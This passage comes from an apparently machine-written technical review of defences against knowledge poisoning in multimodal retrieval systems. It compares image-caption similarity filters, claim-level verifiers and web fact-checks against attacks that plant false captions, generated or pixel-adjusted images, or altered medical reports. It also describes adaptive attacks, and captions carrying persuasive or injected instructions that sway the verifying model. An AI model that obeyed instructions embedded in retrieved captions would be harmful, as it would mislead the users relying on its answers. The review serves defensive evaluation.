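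The curves also compare groups of captions, so they don't show how the score differs between the two captions of each image. When someone edits an existing entry, the operator knows the old caption's score and can compare it with the new one. If false edits usually lowered the score slightly, this comparison could show the pattern even if the group curves overlapped almost completely. However, honest edits can also lower the score, for example by adding a name or a date, and a new entry has no earlier caption to compare with. The method would need to be tested separately.

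Edemacu and Shokri also didn't run the check inside the retrieval system. They measured scores for all the planted captions, but only those that reach the generator can do harm. The captions closest to the question might fit their images better or worse than the rest, so the check might prevent less or more harm than the curves suggest. Removing low-scoring entries would also remove some true captions, and only running the full system would show the effect on accuracy. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied such a filter before retrieval, though against a different attack, and its generators included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

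Even with these gaps, the overlap is the study's strongest evidence about the check. It doesn't depend on the old generators or on how Edemacu and Shokri counted successes, and it appeared with four different encoders. Their attacker has no access to the retriever, so keeping the choice of encoder secret would probably not help much. The overlap also makes sense geometrically, since a caption about the right subject can be close to both the question and the image even if it gets the detail being asked about wrong.

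### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A detection rate depends on both the defence and the attacks used to test it. The threshold in the earlier worked example caught 97.7% of mismatched entries, but someone who knows that a shop compares pictures with captions will not attach a chair's description to a picture of a door. The 97.7% rate is therefore almost useless for predicting how many of this person's entries the threshold would catch.

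*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified. The attacker can use everything known about the defence and is restricted only by the threat model (the stated limits on what the attacker can do). For a caption check, the threat model might allow any change to the text but none to the pixels.

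Running well-known attacks against a new defence is no substitute for an adaptive test, which uses attacks designed for that defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers developed the well-known attacks against earlier defences, so these attacks may fail against a new one for reasons that a determined attacker could easily work around. Adaptive tests take more effort. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read the paper and code for each of thirteen published defences, looked for reasons it might fail, and built attacks to target them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that don't adapt, which can make a defence look safer than it is.

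In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

A text-only retrieval system provides a closer parallel to the caption check. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence that screens documents when they enter the store, ranks retrieved documents partly by how trustworthy they seem, and compares the answers of three language models. Against the poisoned documents published with PoisonedRAG, the defence cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. They then tested an attacker who knew how the entry filter worked and changed only the documents' formatting. All 500 poisoned documents passed the filter,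 and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence, compared with 56% without it.

The other two layers failed because they relied on the same retrieved text. Once most of that text was poisoned, it distorted the trust ranking and misled all three language models in the same way. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 in a setting where the attack succeeded almost every time. An operator who adds a consistency check to other safeguards should find out whether one false caption can defeat several at once.

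In the study by Mohanty and colleagues, reformatting the documents to avoid the filter also apparently weakened the attack. Without any defence, the original documents succeeded 79% of the time and the reformatted ones 56%. The filter caught none of the reformatted documents, but a defence can still be of some use if avoiding it makes an attack less effective.

The corresponding measurement for a consistency check would compare an attacker who ignores the image with one who must keep the caption's score above the threshold. The drop in success from the first to the second is the protection the check provides against an attacker who knows about it. By the geometric argument, the drop should be small when the question is about something in the picture, because a caption that answers it will usually fit the picture anyway. The drop should be larger when the attacker has to attach the caption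 to a picture of something else.

MM-MEPA is adaptive in this sense because its objective includes the check's rule. It is still a fairly weak attack, since it uses one caption per question and no knowledge of the retriever. A real attacker could plant several captions, or submit a new one each time the check flags the last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests trying many attacks on each test item and counting the most successful one. Suppose a check flags 60% of aligned false captions, far more than the overlapping curves suggest is possible. If an attacker tries three captions per question and the check's errors are independent, the check will flag all three for only about 22% of questions (0.6³).

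## What other tests of the check found

Two other studies ran an image-text similarity filter on a poisoned retrieval store. Unlike MM-MEPA, neither attack includes the filter's rule in its objective, so these tests indicate how often false entries pass when the attacker has not specifically tried to get past the check.

### Pictures generated to fit false captions

Ha and colleagues report one of these tests in the version of their study published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In their targeted attack, the attacker adds one entry per question and supplies both the image and the text. A language model generates a wrong answer and a caption that supports it, and an image generator produces a picture from the caption. For example, one question is what the tennis player Virginia Ruzici is wearing around her neck. The right answer is a medal, but the planted caption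 describes a scarf and the planted picture shows one.

The check flagged none of these entries. It used CLIP similarity, with the threshold set so that 5% of genuine MultimodalQA pairs fell below it. (The study doesn't give the threshold's value or the version of CLIP used for the filter.) The check also flagged none of the entries in a second variant, where the attacker also adjusts the picture's pixels to bring its embedding closer to the question's.

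A detection rate of 0% is worse than picking entries at random. The MultimodalQA test had 125 questions, so if the false pairs had scored like genuine ones, the check would have flagged about six of them. The chance of flagging none would have been 0.95¹²⁵, or about 1 in 600. The false pairs evidently fit together better than many genuine pairs do, probably because the generator draws what the caption describes, while a genuine caption often includes names and dates that no picture can show. A stricter threshold would therefore mostly reject more genuine entries.

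Without the filter, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 22% and 46% of the MultimodalQA questions, depending on the reranking method and the models. With adjusted pixels, the range was 38% to 57%. Ha and colleagues did not measure answers with the filter on, but since the filter removed no false entries, the attack should work about as well with it. However, a 5% false rejection rate would remove the only correct entry for about one MultimodalQA question in twenty.

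In the same study, Ha and colleagues attached the false captions to irrelevant photographs. The check would probably have caught these pairs, but the retriever ranks entries by image alone and never fetched them. The system gave the attacker's answer to 5.6% of questions, close to the 4.8% found with blank images. The results for noisy copies of the right images are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error. The check would be more useful in a system that also ranks by caption, where a mismatched entry can reach the top.

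The image generator took only 8.8 seconds to make each matching picture, and a faster setting that took 4.9 seconds barely changed the results.

### One picture for every question

Ha and colleagues' global attack is meant to spoil the answers to all questions at once. The attacker, who needs access to the retriever's encoders, starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until its embedding is close to the questions as a group. The attacker then adds a caption stating that the entry is relevant to every query. Five such entries reduced accuracy on MultimodalQA from 59.2% to 8.8%. In a stronger version, the attacker also has access to the reranker and generator and plants a single entry, which reduced accuracy on WebQA from 26.0% to 0.4%. That version was more fragile, reducing accuracy on MultimodalQA by less than five percentage points when the reranker and the generator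 were different models.

The filter flagged none of the global entries, but there were only five in one version and one in the other. The percentages in the study's table of detection rates appear to be shares of questions rather than entries, since another detector's rates against these attacks, 3.2% and 4.0%, are possible with 125 questions but not with five entries or one. Counting the same entry once for each question doesn't provide 125 independent tests.

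Ha and colleagues attribute the result to the attack's tuning, which moves the image's embedding towards the region occupied by text and so also brings it close to its caption. Two captions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 in CLIP, so an image embedding in the middle of the text cluster could score around 0.5 with almost any caption, which is higher than most genuine pairs score.

If so, an operator could flag suspiciously high scores as well as low ones. Rescoring entries with a different encoder might also work, because Ha and colleagues found that the global images' embeddings shifted substantially from one retriever to another. They tested neither idea, and neither would help much against the targeted attack with unadjusted pictures, because those pictures do show what their captions describe.

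### Altered scans and reworded reports

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also published at ACL in July 2026, describes M3Att, an attack on a system that stores medical scans with their reports. When a user submits a scan, the retriever looks for similar stored scans without using the reports. The attacker can't see users' questions or the models' parameters but has a sample of scans like those in the store.

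The attacker slightly alters the pixels of 40 genuine scans to bring each one close to a common type of scan, then adds them to the store, making up less than 1% of it. A language model changes the severity, diagnosis or recommended follow-up in their reports. For example, viral pneumonia might become pulmonary oedema, which can look similar on a scan. The changes are meant to be subtle enough that the generator doesn't correct them.

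The researchers tested three filters. The first discards entries with low image-text similarity before retrieval. Image clustering removes dense groups of near-identical images as well as outliers, and high-score truncation drops results that are unusually similar to the query. They conclude that all three left retrieval success "largely unchanged". The table shows the share of questions for which at least one poisoned entry appeared among the top results, using chest X-rays from the IU X-Ray collection and a CLIP retriever.

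| Defence | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Image clustering | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| High-score truncation | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |

"Largely unchanged" fairly describes the first column but not the last. The consistency filter reduced top-5 success by 18 percentage points, more than any of the other six defences tested. The filter must have removed some of the 40 poisoned entries, because removing only clean entries could not have moved poisoned ones down the ranking.

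Whether that makes the check useful depends on how many clean entries it also removed, but the paper gives no threshold or false rejection rate. Losing 2% of genuine reports might be acceptable in exchange for this protection, but losing 40% would not be. The benefit also depends on how many entries reach the generator. A system that passes on only the top result would hardly benefit, while one that passes on five would pass on poisoned entries noticeably less often.

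The researchers did not measure answers with the filter on. Without it, they tested several generators on true-or-false questions about another X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, and rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. GPT-5 scored 73.2% on average with a clean store and 63.5% under attack with the CLIP retriever. On questions for which the system retrieved a poisoned entry, it scored 50.0%, which is worse than the 61.3% it achieved without any retrieval. (The results table labels this group of questions "Filtered", but the label has nothing to do with the consistency filter.)

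It is also unclear whether the filter detected the reworded reports or the altered scans. General-purpose versions of CLIP learned mostly from ordinary web images, so they may give similar scores to a chest X-ray's own report and to another patient's. If so, changing "acute" to "chronic" would be unlikely to affect the score much. The pixel changes could have lowered the scores instead, by moving each scan's embedding away from that of its report. Running the filter on reworded reports with unaltered scans would distinguish between these explanations.

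Sending flagged reports to a person may not help much either. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, two doctoral students in medicine tried to find the reworded reports in a pool of 200 texts. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.09 when the pool contained two reworded reports and 0.49 when it contained twenty.

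### When similarity costs the attacker nothing

Li and colleagues ran a CLIPScore filter on poisoned training data, not on a retrieval store, and it caught 36.5% of poisoned pairs on average. Five of its six successes were against attacks on image-text pre-training. It largely failed against eight of the nine attacks on models that write answers about images.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on training data works through the combined influence of many examples, and the similarity within each pair doesn't limit that influence. An attacker can therefore make every pair look normal without weakening the attack. They argue that defenders should look for properties that an attacker can't hide without making the attack less effective.

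Their mathematics doesn't carry over to retrieval, where a single entry can change an answer. But the principle suggests judging a consistency check by how much less successful an attacker is when image and text have to match.

### What a matching pair costs

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on this effect in *Poisoned-MRAG*, although they did not set out to measure it. Their retriever compares the user's photograph and question with the image and text of each entry, and the attacker plants five image-text pairs per question. The simplest method is to copy the user's photograph and attach a false text, such as a description of Buckingham Palace beside a picture of the White House. The attacker needs no access to the retriever to make these mismatched pairs. On InfoSeek, they led eight vision-language models to give the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average.

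In the matched version, the attacker generates a picture that fits the false text, then adjusts its pixels so that the pair ranks high for the user's photograph and question. This attack requires full access to the retriever and succeeded 90% of the time. On OVEN, a benchmark for identifying what a photograph shows, the average success rates were 94% for mismatched pairs and 86% for matched ones.

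Liu and colleagues say they matched the pairs mainly because of moderation. Sites such as Wikipedia may have people review pictures and descriptions, and a reviewer would notice the wrong building. A fraudulent product listing also has to look genuine to shoppers. They therefore designed the matched attack to pass human review, but did not try a similarity filter or measure the similarity within either kind of pair.

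A filter might not agree with a human reviewer. An image of the White House and a description of a palace might score fairly well because they have enough in common. The pixel changes in the matched version pull the picture's embedding towards the user's photograph and possibly away from its own text, so a check that used the retriever's encoder could even score some matched pairs lower than mismatched ones. In the DSPrompt tests, though, re-ranking by image-text agreement did little against the matched attack.

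One of Liu and colleagues' control experiments, which left out the pixel changes, makes the downside of matching clearer. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer. In all three cases, the planted text included the user's question.

| Planted pair | InfoSeek | OVEN |
|---|---|---|
| The user's photograph with a false text | 98% | 96% |
| A generated picture that fits the false text | 28% | 22% |
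| The same kind of picture with adjusted pixels | 94% | 88% |

If a perfect consistency check forced the attacker to use unaltered, matching pictures, the attack's success rate on InfoSeek would fall from 98% to 28%. Most attacks would then fail because a picture of the false answer doesn't look like the user's photograph. Adjusting the pixels recovers nearly all of the lost success but also gives defenders something else to target.

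Liu and colleagues tested one such defence, called purification, which reconstructs every image to erase small pixel changes. On OVEN, it cut the success rate of matched pairs by 66 percentage points, to about the 22% achieved without pixel changes, but cut that of mismatched pairs by only 4 points. A consistency check might catch some of the mismatched pairs that still succeed, but nobody has tested the two defences together. Purification also lowered accuracy on a clean store from 82% to 70%, and processing 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four data-centre graphics cards.

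The other three defences also affected the two kinds of pair differently:

- Rewording the questions reduced success on InfoSeek from 94% to 74% for matched pairs, but only from 98% to 95% for mismatched ones.
- Removing duplicate images reduced the success of mismatched pairs to 54%, because all five contained the same photograph. It had no effect on matched pairs.
- Searching by image alone or text alone weakened both attacks, but accuracy on a clean store fell from 95% to 35% and 15% respectively.

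Matching the planted image to its false caption weakened the attack so much in this study because users searched with photographs. The image had to resemble the user's photograph to rank high and resemble the false answer to pass the check. In Ha and colleagues' system, users only type a question, so a picture of the false answer can both be relevant to the question and fit its caption. A consistency check is therefore likely to offer more protection when users search with photographs, if the false claim is about something the photograph shows. M3Att's users also submit images, but its reworded reports still roughly fit the scans.

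### Contradictions that may still score high

*How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework called MedThreatRAG, which includes an attack built around contradictions between a scan and its report. The attack is designed to maximise both the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings and the probability that the model gives a misleading answer, such as "Normal Bone". If the optimisation succeeds, the scan and report would score as a good match on an embedding check, even though a radiologist would see the contradiction.

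Zuo and colleagues describe the contradictions as plausible enough to evade conventional filters, but they did not test any filter. In their closing guidelines, they recommend scoring whether each image supports its text and dropping pairs with a strong contradiction. This check is stricter than cosine similarity, but they did not test it either.

Without a filter, the strongest attack, which combined poisoned text and images at a rate of 35%, lowered the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5's F1 score on questions about IU X-Ray from 79.0 with clean retrieval to 51.4. The model scored 58.0 without any retrieval. The results table doesn't list the contradictory pairs separately, so their contribution is unclear. The 35% poisoning rate is also far higher than M3Att's rate of under 1%.

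### The studies compared

Some studies ran a filter, one compared the score distributions of true and false captions, and the rest support only inferences about the check from how the attack works. The table also shows whether each attack was designed to keep image and text consistent.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Designed with the check in mind? | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
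| Edemacu and Shokri | Text | Yes | True and false captions score almost alike | Overlapping distributions |
| Ha and colleagues, targeted | Image and text | No | 0% caught at 5% false rejection | Actual filter |
| Ha and colleagues, global | Image and text | No | 0% caught at 5% false rejection | Actual filter, but only one or five entries |
| *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Image and text | No, but designed to look plausible | Top-5 retrieval success down from 75.9% to 57.9% | Actual filter, false rejection rate not given |
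| Li and colleagues, 19 attacks on training data | Image, text or both | Varies by attack | 36.5% caught at 4.6% false rejection | Actual filter |
| Liu and colleagues, mismatched | Image and text | No | Filter might catch some pairs | Inference |
| Liu and colleagues, matched | Image and text | For human moderators | Many pairs would probably pass | Inference, plus a re-ranking test in the DSPrompt study |
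| Zuo and colleagues | Image and text | Partly, since it rewards similarity | Pairs would probably pass | Inference |
| Ju and colleagues | Pixels | No, but keeps captions accurate | Depends on the encoder | Inference |
| Liang and colleagues | Image details | No | Other filters tested instead | Inference |

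## Checks that test a caption claim by claim against the image

A similarity filter gives each entry a single score, which can stay high when one detail of the caption is wrong. A claim-level check splits the caption into separate statements, and a vision-language model judges whether the image supports each one, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. These judgments also show a reviewer which part of the caption to look at.

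### Turning a caption into questions

Researchers developed many of these methods to grade AI-generated pictures, where the question is whether the picture matches the prompt. The same procedure works on a stored photograph and its caption. A recent version comes from Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, and it needs no training:

1. A vision-language model reads the caption and writes yes/no questions, each about one visible detail.
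2. The model answers each question from the image alone. Let v be the probability of "yes" and v′ the probability of "no".
3. The model answers the same question from the caption alone, as if describing a picture that matched it. Call these probabilities t and t′.
4. The agreement between the two answers is a = t·v + t′·v′.
5. The weight of the question is w = |t − t′|, which is near 0 if the caption leaves the answer open.
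6. The claim score is the weighted average D = Σ w·a / Σ w. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
7. The model also answers one question about whether the image shows the whole caption. The probability of "yes" is H.
8. The final score is (D + H) / 2.

Suppose a photograph shows a green armchair with wooden legs, and the shop sells the chair in green, grey and blue. Someone gives it the caption "A green armchair with metal legs, also available in red". The claim about the colour is true, the one about the legs is false and visible, and the one about red is false and invisible. The instructions forbid questions that need knowledge from outside the picture, so the model can't ask whether the shop sells a red version. It has to replace that question with one that the picture can answer. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

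| Question | "Yes" from the image (v) | "Yes" from the caption (t) | Agreement (a) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the armchair green? | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Are the legs made of metal? | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Is there a red armchair in the picture? | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The weighted average D is 0.53. If H is 0.20, the final score is 0.37. The low agreement on the legs reveals the false claim that the image can disprove. The claim about red has almost no effect, since D would still be 0.53 without that question. A true claim that the chair comes in grey would have a similarly small effect.

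An operator should look at the lowest agreement score for any claim as well as the average. If a caption has nine accurate details and one false one, scored as in the table, the average would be about 0.87 and the entry might well pass. Averaging suits the original purpose of ranking pictures, but it can hide a single false detail, which is enough to poison a caption.

The caption-only answers in step 3 are mainly for handling negation. For "a chair without armrests", the natural question is whether the chair has armrests, and the correct answer is no. Earlier methods counted only "yes" as correct, so they penalised images that matched a negated caption. Ramos and colleagues compared the two scoring rules on NegBench, where a model picks the correct caption out of four. With the same questions and model, counting only "yes" as correct gave 19% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing,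 while measuring agreement with the caption-only answers gave 88%.

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) uses a simpler method. It gives the model each statement with the words "True or False?" and compares the probabilities of the two answers. A language model then rewrites the caption without the statements that failed. A retrieval operator could do the same to keep a useful entry that has one wrong detail, instead of removing it.

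### Entailment between image and text

Another family of methods borrows from the study of entailment, which asks whether one text follows from another, but uses an image as the evidence instead of a text. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) counts a text as aligned with an image only if the image accurately represents every detail in the text. The image may also show things the text doesn't mention.

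Visual entailment usually has three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (the image leaves the matter open). In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) tested whether splitting a statement into single facts helps a model choose the right label. They ran two open models, each with 8 billion parameters, on SNLI-VE, a benchmark that pairs real photographs with short statements.

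Judging each fact separately did slightly worse than judging the whole statement. Across 17,901 test items, it corrected 468 of the whole-statement method's errors but introduced 644 new ones. A fact can lose its meaning without the rest of the sentence, and one wrong verdict is enough to change the combined label. Showing the model all the facts together, as parts of one statement, worked slightly better than leaving the statement whole.

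Vethiappan and colleagues got their best result by collecting twelve predictions per item, from different models, prompts and ways of presenting the statement. A small classifier then chose the final label from the pattern of predictions, without access to the image or the text. It reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best single prediction and 76.9% for a majority vote. For 94.1% of the items, at least one of the twelve predictions was right, so there is still much to gain from choosing better among them. (OFA, a model trained on the benchmark's own examples, had already reached 91.2% in 2022.)

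### Matching phrases to parts of the image

A model may miss an earring because it takes up a tiny part of the image. Region-level methods first locate the part of the image that a phrase refers to, then check the phrase against that part. *Mismatch Quest* (2023) was an early attempt to mark both the wrong phrase in a caption and the corresponding region of the image.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *REVEALER*, trained a model to do this in three stages. For each element of the text, it draws boxes around the relevant regions, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 0 to 1. If it can't find a suitable region, it returns no box and judges the whole image. Boxes help only when they are in the right place:

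| Boxes | Share of cases | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Misplaced | 8.1% | 76.3% |
| None drawn | 12.4% | 81.2% |

Misplaced boxes were worse than no boxes. They also made the explanations less reliable, with 46.2% describing things that weren't in the picture, compared with 8.4% when the boxes were accurate. Shi and colleagues therefore raised the confidence needed to draw a box, which improved accuracy on abstract elements by 4.2 percentage points.

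Boxes can also save a reviewer time. In one example from Vethiappan and colleagues, their system checked the statement "A skater is being photographed" and marked a person on a bicycle. For a contradicted claim, the box has to show what is there instead. Neutral claims get no box, because no part of the image would confirm or contradict them.

### Writing a fresh caption and comparing texts

An operator can also have a model describe the image without seeing the stored caption, then compare the two descriptions. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) provides evidence that comparing text with text can reveal changed details. It tested how well six encoders could tell true captions from false ones on SugarCrepe, using only each caption's similarity to other captions that people had written for the same image. The encoders averaged 85.3%, compared with 63.1% when the other captions came from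 a random different image, so most of the benefit came from accurate descriptions of the right image.

This comparison still used embeddings, and it did poorly on false captions with swapped attributes. Its accuracy on ARO's attribute test was 67.9%, compared with 79.0% for a small language model that scored captions only on how natural they sounded. A language model that compares the descriptions statement by statement should be more accurate on swaps.

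*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes such a procedure for grading machine-written captions. A model compares a new caption with a trusted one and lists the contradictions, additions and omissions, then checks each contradiction and addition against the image. The image check matters because a difference between two captions doesn't show which one is wrong. A knowledge base has no trusted caption, so the fresh description would have to serve as one.

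A general description may leave out the disputed detail, such as the rooster's toes, and then it can't contradict a false claim about it. Asking about the detail directly avoids this problem.

### How accurate the current methods are

Ramos and colleagues compared several methods with human ratings of how well generated pictures matched their text. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that a method ranks the pairs exactly as people do and 0 means no relationship.

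| Method | Model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| One question about the whole caption | CLIP-FlanT5, from 2024 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| One question about the whole caption | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.734 | 0.788 | 0.673 |

Most of the improvement over CLIPScore comes from using a model that processes the image and text together, and much of the rest comes from newer models. Splitting the caption raises these correlations only slightly. It is mainly useful to an operator because it identifies the doubtful claim.

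The gap is just as wide on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two images with two captions made of the same words. A model passes an item only if it gets every comparison right. Guessing would pass 16.7% of items, and *CompoSET* (2026) reports 7.5% for a standard version of CLIP. With Qwen3.6-27B, DEPICT passed 75.7% and the single question passed 76.7%.

Accuracy on individual claims is more relevant to a check that gives separate verdicts. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was right 81 to 84% of the time on four benchmarks when it answered questions about each element. Locating the elements first raised this by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The model they trained, which has only 8 billion parameters, was right 85 to 87% of the time.

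*UniGenBench++* (2025) found similar accuracy when it compared models' verdicts with the majority view of five people. GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority on 87% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 86% and the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 76%. These percentages overstate the models' skill, because most of the requirements were met and a model could often be right by marking them as met. Gemini's Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.53. Together with the 86%, that implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement.

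Error rates of this size cause many false alarms when a caption contains several claims. If a model wrongly rejected 13% of true claims and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about half of all accurate captions that make five claims (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The rate for true claims may well be lower, since the 13% for GPT-5.6 counts both true claims rejected and false claims accepted. An operator needs the rate for true claims alone, measured on the store's own captions, because most of these benchmarks use generated pictures and a model may do better or worse on product photographs.

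### What a check costs

Computing the cosine similarity between two stored embeddings of 4,096 numbers each takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 54 billion operations to process one token. DEPICT runs such a model about 13 times per caption on average, once to write the questions and about 12 times to answer them.

Ramos and colleagues measured the time on one Nvidia B300 data-centre chip, with Qwen3.5-27B processing many pairs at once. They did not time a cosine computation. The last column applies their averages to a store of 100,000 entries.

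| Method | Runs of the model per pair | Time per pair | Time for 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole caption | 1 | 0.099 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| DEPICT | 12.9 | 0.492 seconds | 13.7 hours |

For comparison, CLIPScore would take 25 minutes on the consumer graphics card that Hessel and colleagues used in 2021. A one-time scan with DEPICT is still practical for many operators. Writing the questions takes most of the time, but a shop that uses one description for several photographs can write them once and reuse them.

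Checking entries just before the generator answers is harder to justify. Five entries would take about 2.5 seconds at the average rate, and probably longer if the system can't process them in a large batch. The twelve predictions that Vethiappan and colleagues collect would take longer still, because the models write explanations of up to 700 tokens.

### No test yet on poisoned captions

No published study has run a claim-by-claim image check on a knowledge base poisoned with false captions. Edemacu and Shokri suggest region-level alignment for future work but did not test it. Li and colleagues note that some filters for training data use a vision-language model to check whether image and text agree, but an attack on training data works differently from one on a knowledge base.

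Claim-by-claim checks should work better than cosine similarity, at least against MM-MEPA. Its questions come from benchmarks in which the image is supposed to supply the answer, so many of the false captions probably misstate something visible. For example, a check can test the claim that P. Susheela wears stud earrings by looking at her ears. However, Edemacu and Shokri also allowed captions that invent a procedure or background, and a photograph may not show whether those are true.

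An attacker could adapt to this check as easily as to the cosine check, by generating several captions and keeping one that passes. But an accurate claim check would restrict the attacker more than a cosine threshold, which requires only a caption on roughly the right subject. The falsehood would have to be one that the picture doesn't contradict, which rules out wrong answers to many questions about the picture itself. Measuring this benefit would take the same kind of adaptive test as for the cosine check.

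### Claims that no pixel can settle

Even a perfect verifier couldn't settle the claim about the red chair. What happens to such a claim depends on the method:

| Source | Treatment of a claim that the image doesn't settle |
|---|---|
| *What You See is What You Read?* | Counts as a mismatch |
| Ramos and colleagues | Gets no direct question |
| Vethiappan and colleagues | Gets the label "neutral" |
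| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Counts as not false |
| *A Glance Is All You Need* | Fails if "true" is no more probable than "false" |

The last method gives a claim with equal p_true and p_false the same score as one that the image plainly contradicts. Its formula is h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε)), where ε is a small constant, so any claim whose p_true is no higher than its p_false gets the maximum score, −log ε.

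A strict rule that rejects every claim the image can't settle would flag most news captions because of their names and dates. A lenient rule that accepts such claims would let through false prices, dates and places of origin. In a store like the one Ju and colleagues attacked, where most questions were about such facts, the lenient rule would miss most of the falsehoods that matter. The best option is to give these claims a separate verdict, "unsettled", and check them against other evidence.

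This works only if the model recognises which claims are unsettled, and models are least accurate on those. In experiments by Vethiappan and colleagues, majority voting identified only 55.1% of the unsettled, or "neutral", statements, and the trained classifier identified 68.2%. The models seldom confused entailment with contradiction but often confused neutral with both. Some unsupported claims would therefore pass as confirmed.

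How the system splits the caption into claims also matters. *IntroConformal* (2026) instructs the system to leave out opinions such as "a majestic sight" and to remove hedges, so "possibly made of oak" becomes "made of oak". Removing hedges is sensible here because a generator might drop the "possibly" when it repeats the claim.

### Pictures altered to support the caption

A claim check uses the image as evidence, so it fails if the attacker controls the image. A verifier that correctly interprets the generated picture of a scarf from Ha and colleagues' attack will confirm the false caption.

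Liang and colleagues include such a check in their attack. One model plans a small edit to a real photograph, another makes the edit, and a third accepts the result only if it clearly supports the attacker's false answer to a question. About 73% of the edited pictures passed on the first attempt. When six vision-language models received only the edited picture and the question, they gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. The rate was 86.9% for changed colours, but 58.0% for changed counts and 53.9% for changed layouts. If someone captioned these pictures with the false answers, a claim check would probably accept many of the captions, particularly those about colour.

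Liang and colleagues tried two other defences on 180 edited pictures. TruFor, a program that looks for traces of image editing, blocked 7 of them. The second defence had GPT-5.4 write a new caption for each picture, then ran the caption through a detector for hostile instructions and a web-based fact-check. It blocked 41. The new captions often left out the altered detail, so the fact-check had nothing false to find.

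Altered pictures with true captions, like those in Ju and colleagues' attack, would also pass.

### Verifiers swayed by the text

The text being checked can also sway the model checking it. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* took 920 questions about images that 11 models had all answered correctly and added one message arguing for a wrong answer. The messages used repetition, false reasoning, claims of expertise or emotional language. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. GPT-4o-mini fell to 16.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 84.6%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 62.3% when the message merely insisted on the wrong answer.

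These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched off their reasoning modes, so current models may be harder to mislead. Captions are also usually worded less forcefully than those messages. But an attacker who expects a claim check could add a phrase such as "as the maker's certificate confirms", and the model would read it along with the photograph.

DEPICT partly avoids this problem because the model that processes the image receives one short question instead of the caption. But the question still suggests an answer, and the final step gives the model the whole caption. An operator worried about persuasion could leave out that step and ask open questions, such as "What are the legs made of?". *PDA* (2026), a defence against images altered to fool a model, includes such questions to make the model describe the main object before the system relies on a short caption.

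Hiding the caption has a drawback, since Vethiappan and colleagues found that judging facts without their context led to more errors. As a compromise, DEPICT lets the question writer read the full caption and put the necessary context into each question. This makes the question writer the component most exposed to hostile text. A caption could contain an instruction to ask only about the chair's colour, and the false claim about its legs would then never be checked against the image.

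Ramos and colleagues acknowledge another risk in using one model for both sets of answers. If the model tends to answer "yes" when asked whether a chair has four legs, it may do so for both the caption and a photograph of a three-legged chair, and the error will look like agreement. They suggest using a different model for each set of answers.

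## Checks that use evidence from outside the pair

A photograph of a green armchair can't show whether the shop also sells the chair in red, but the maker's catalogue might. An operator can check such a claim against the web, other entries in the retrieval store, or information a model learned in training. A record of who wrote the caption can also help, though it is direct evidence only about the writer.

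### Fact-checking against the web

In *Vis-Poison*, published in August 2026, Liang and colleagues tested their text checker on their own attack and three earlier ones, which they rebuilt for the same questions. The checker first looks for hostile instructions, then fact-checks the text using the web.

The checker blocked every sample from PoisonedEye, whose text contains instructions to the model. It often blocked samples from PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG (the attack by Ha and colleagues) because their text states the false claim openly, but it blocked only 22.78% of the captions written for Vis-Poison's edited pictures. Those captions often left out the altered detail, so the checker may have blocked some of them for unrelated reasons. If so, it would also block some captions of clean images. The published rates cover only poisoned samples, so an operator would have to measure the false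 rejection rate separately.

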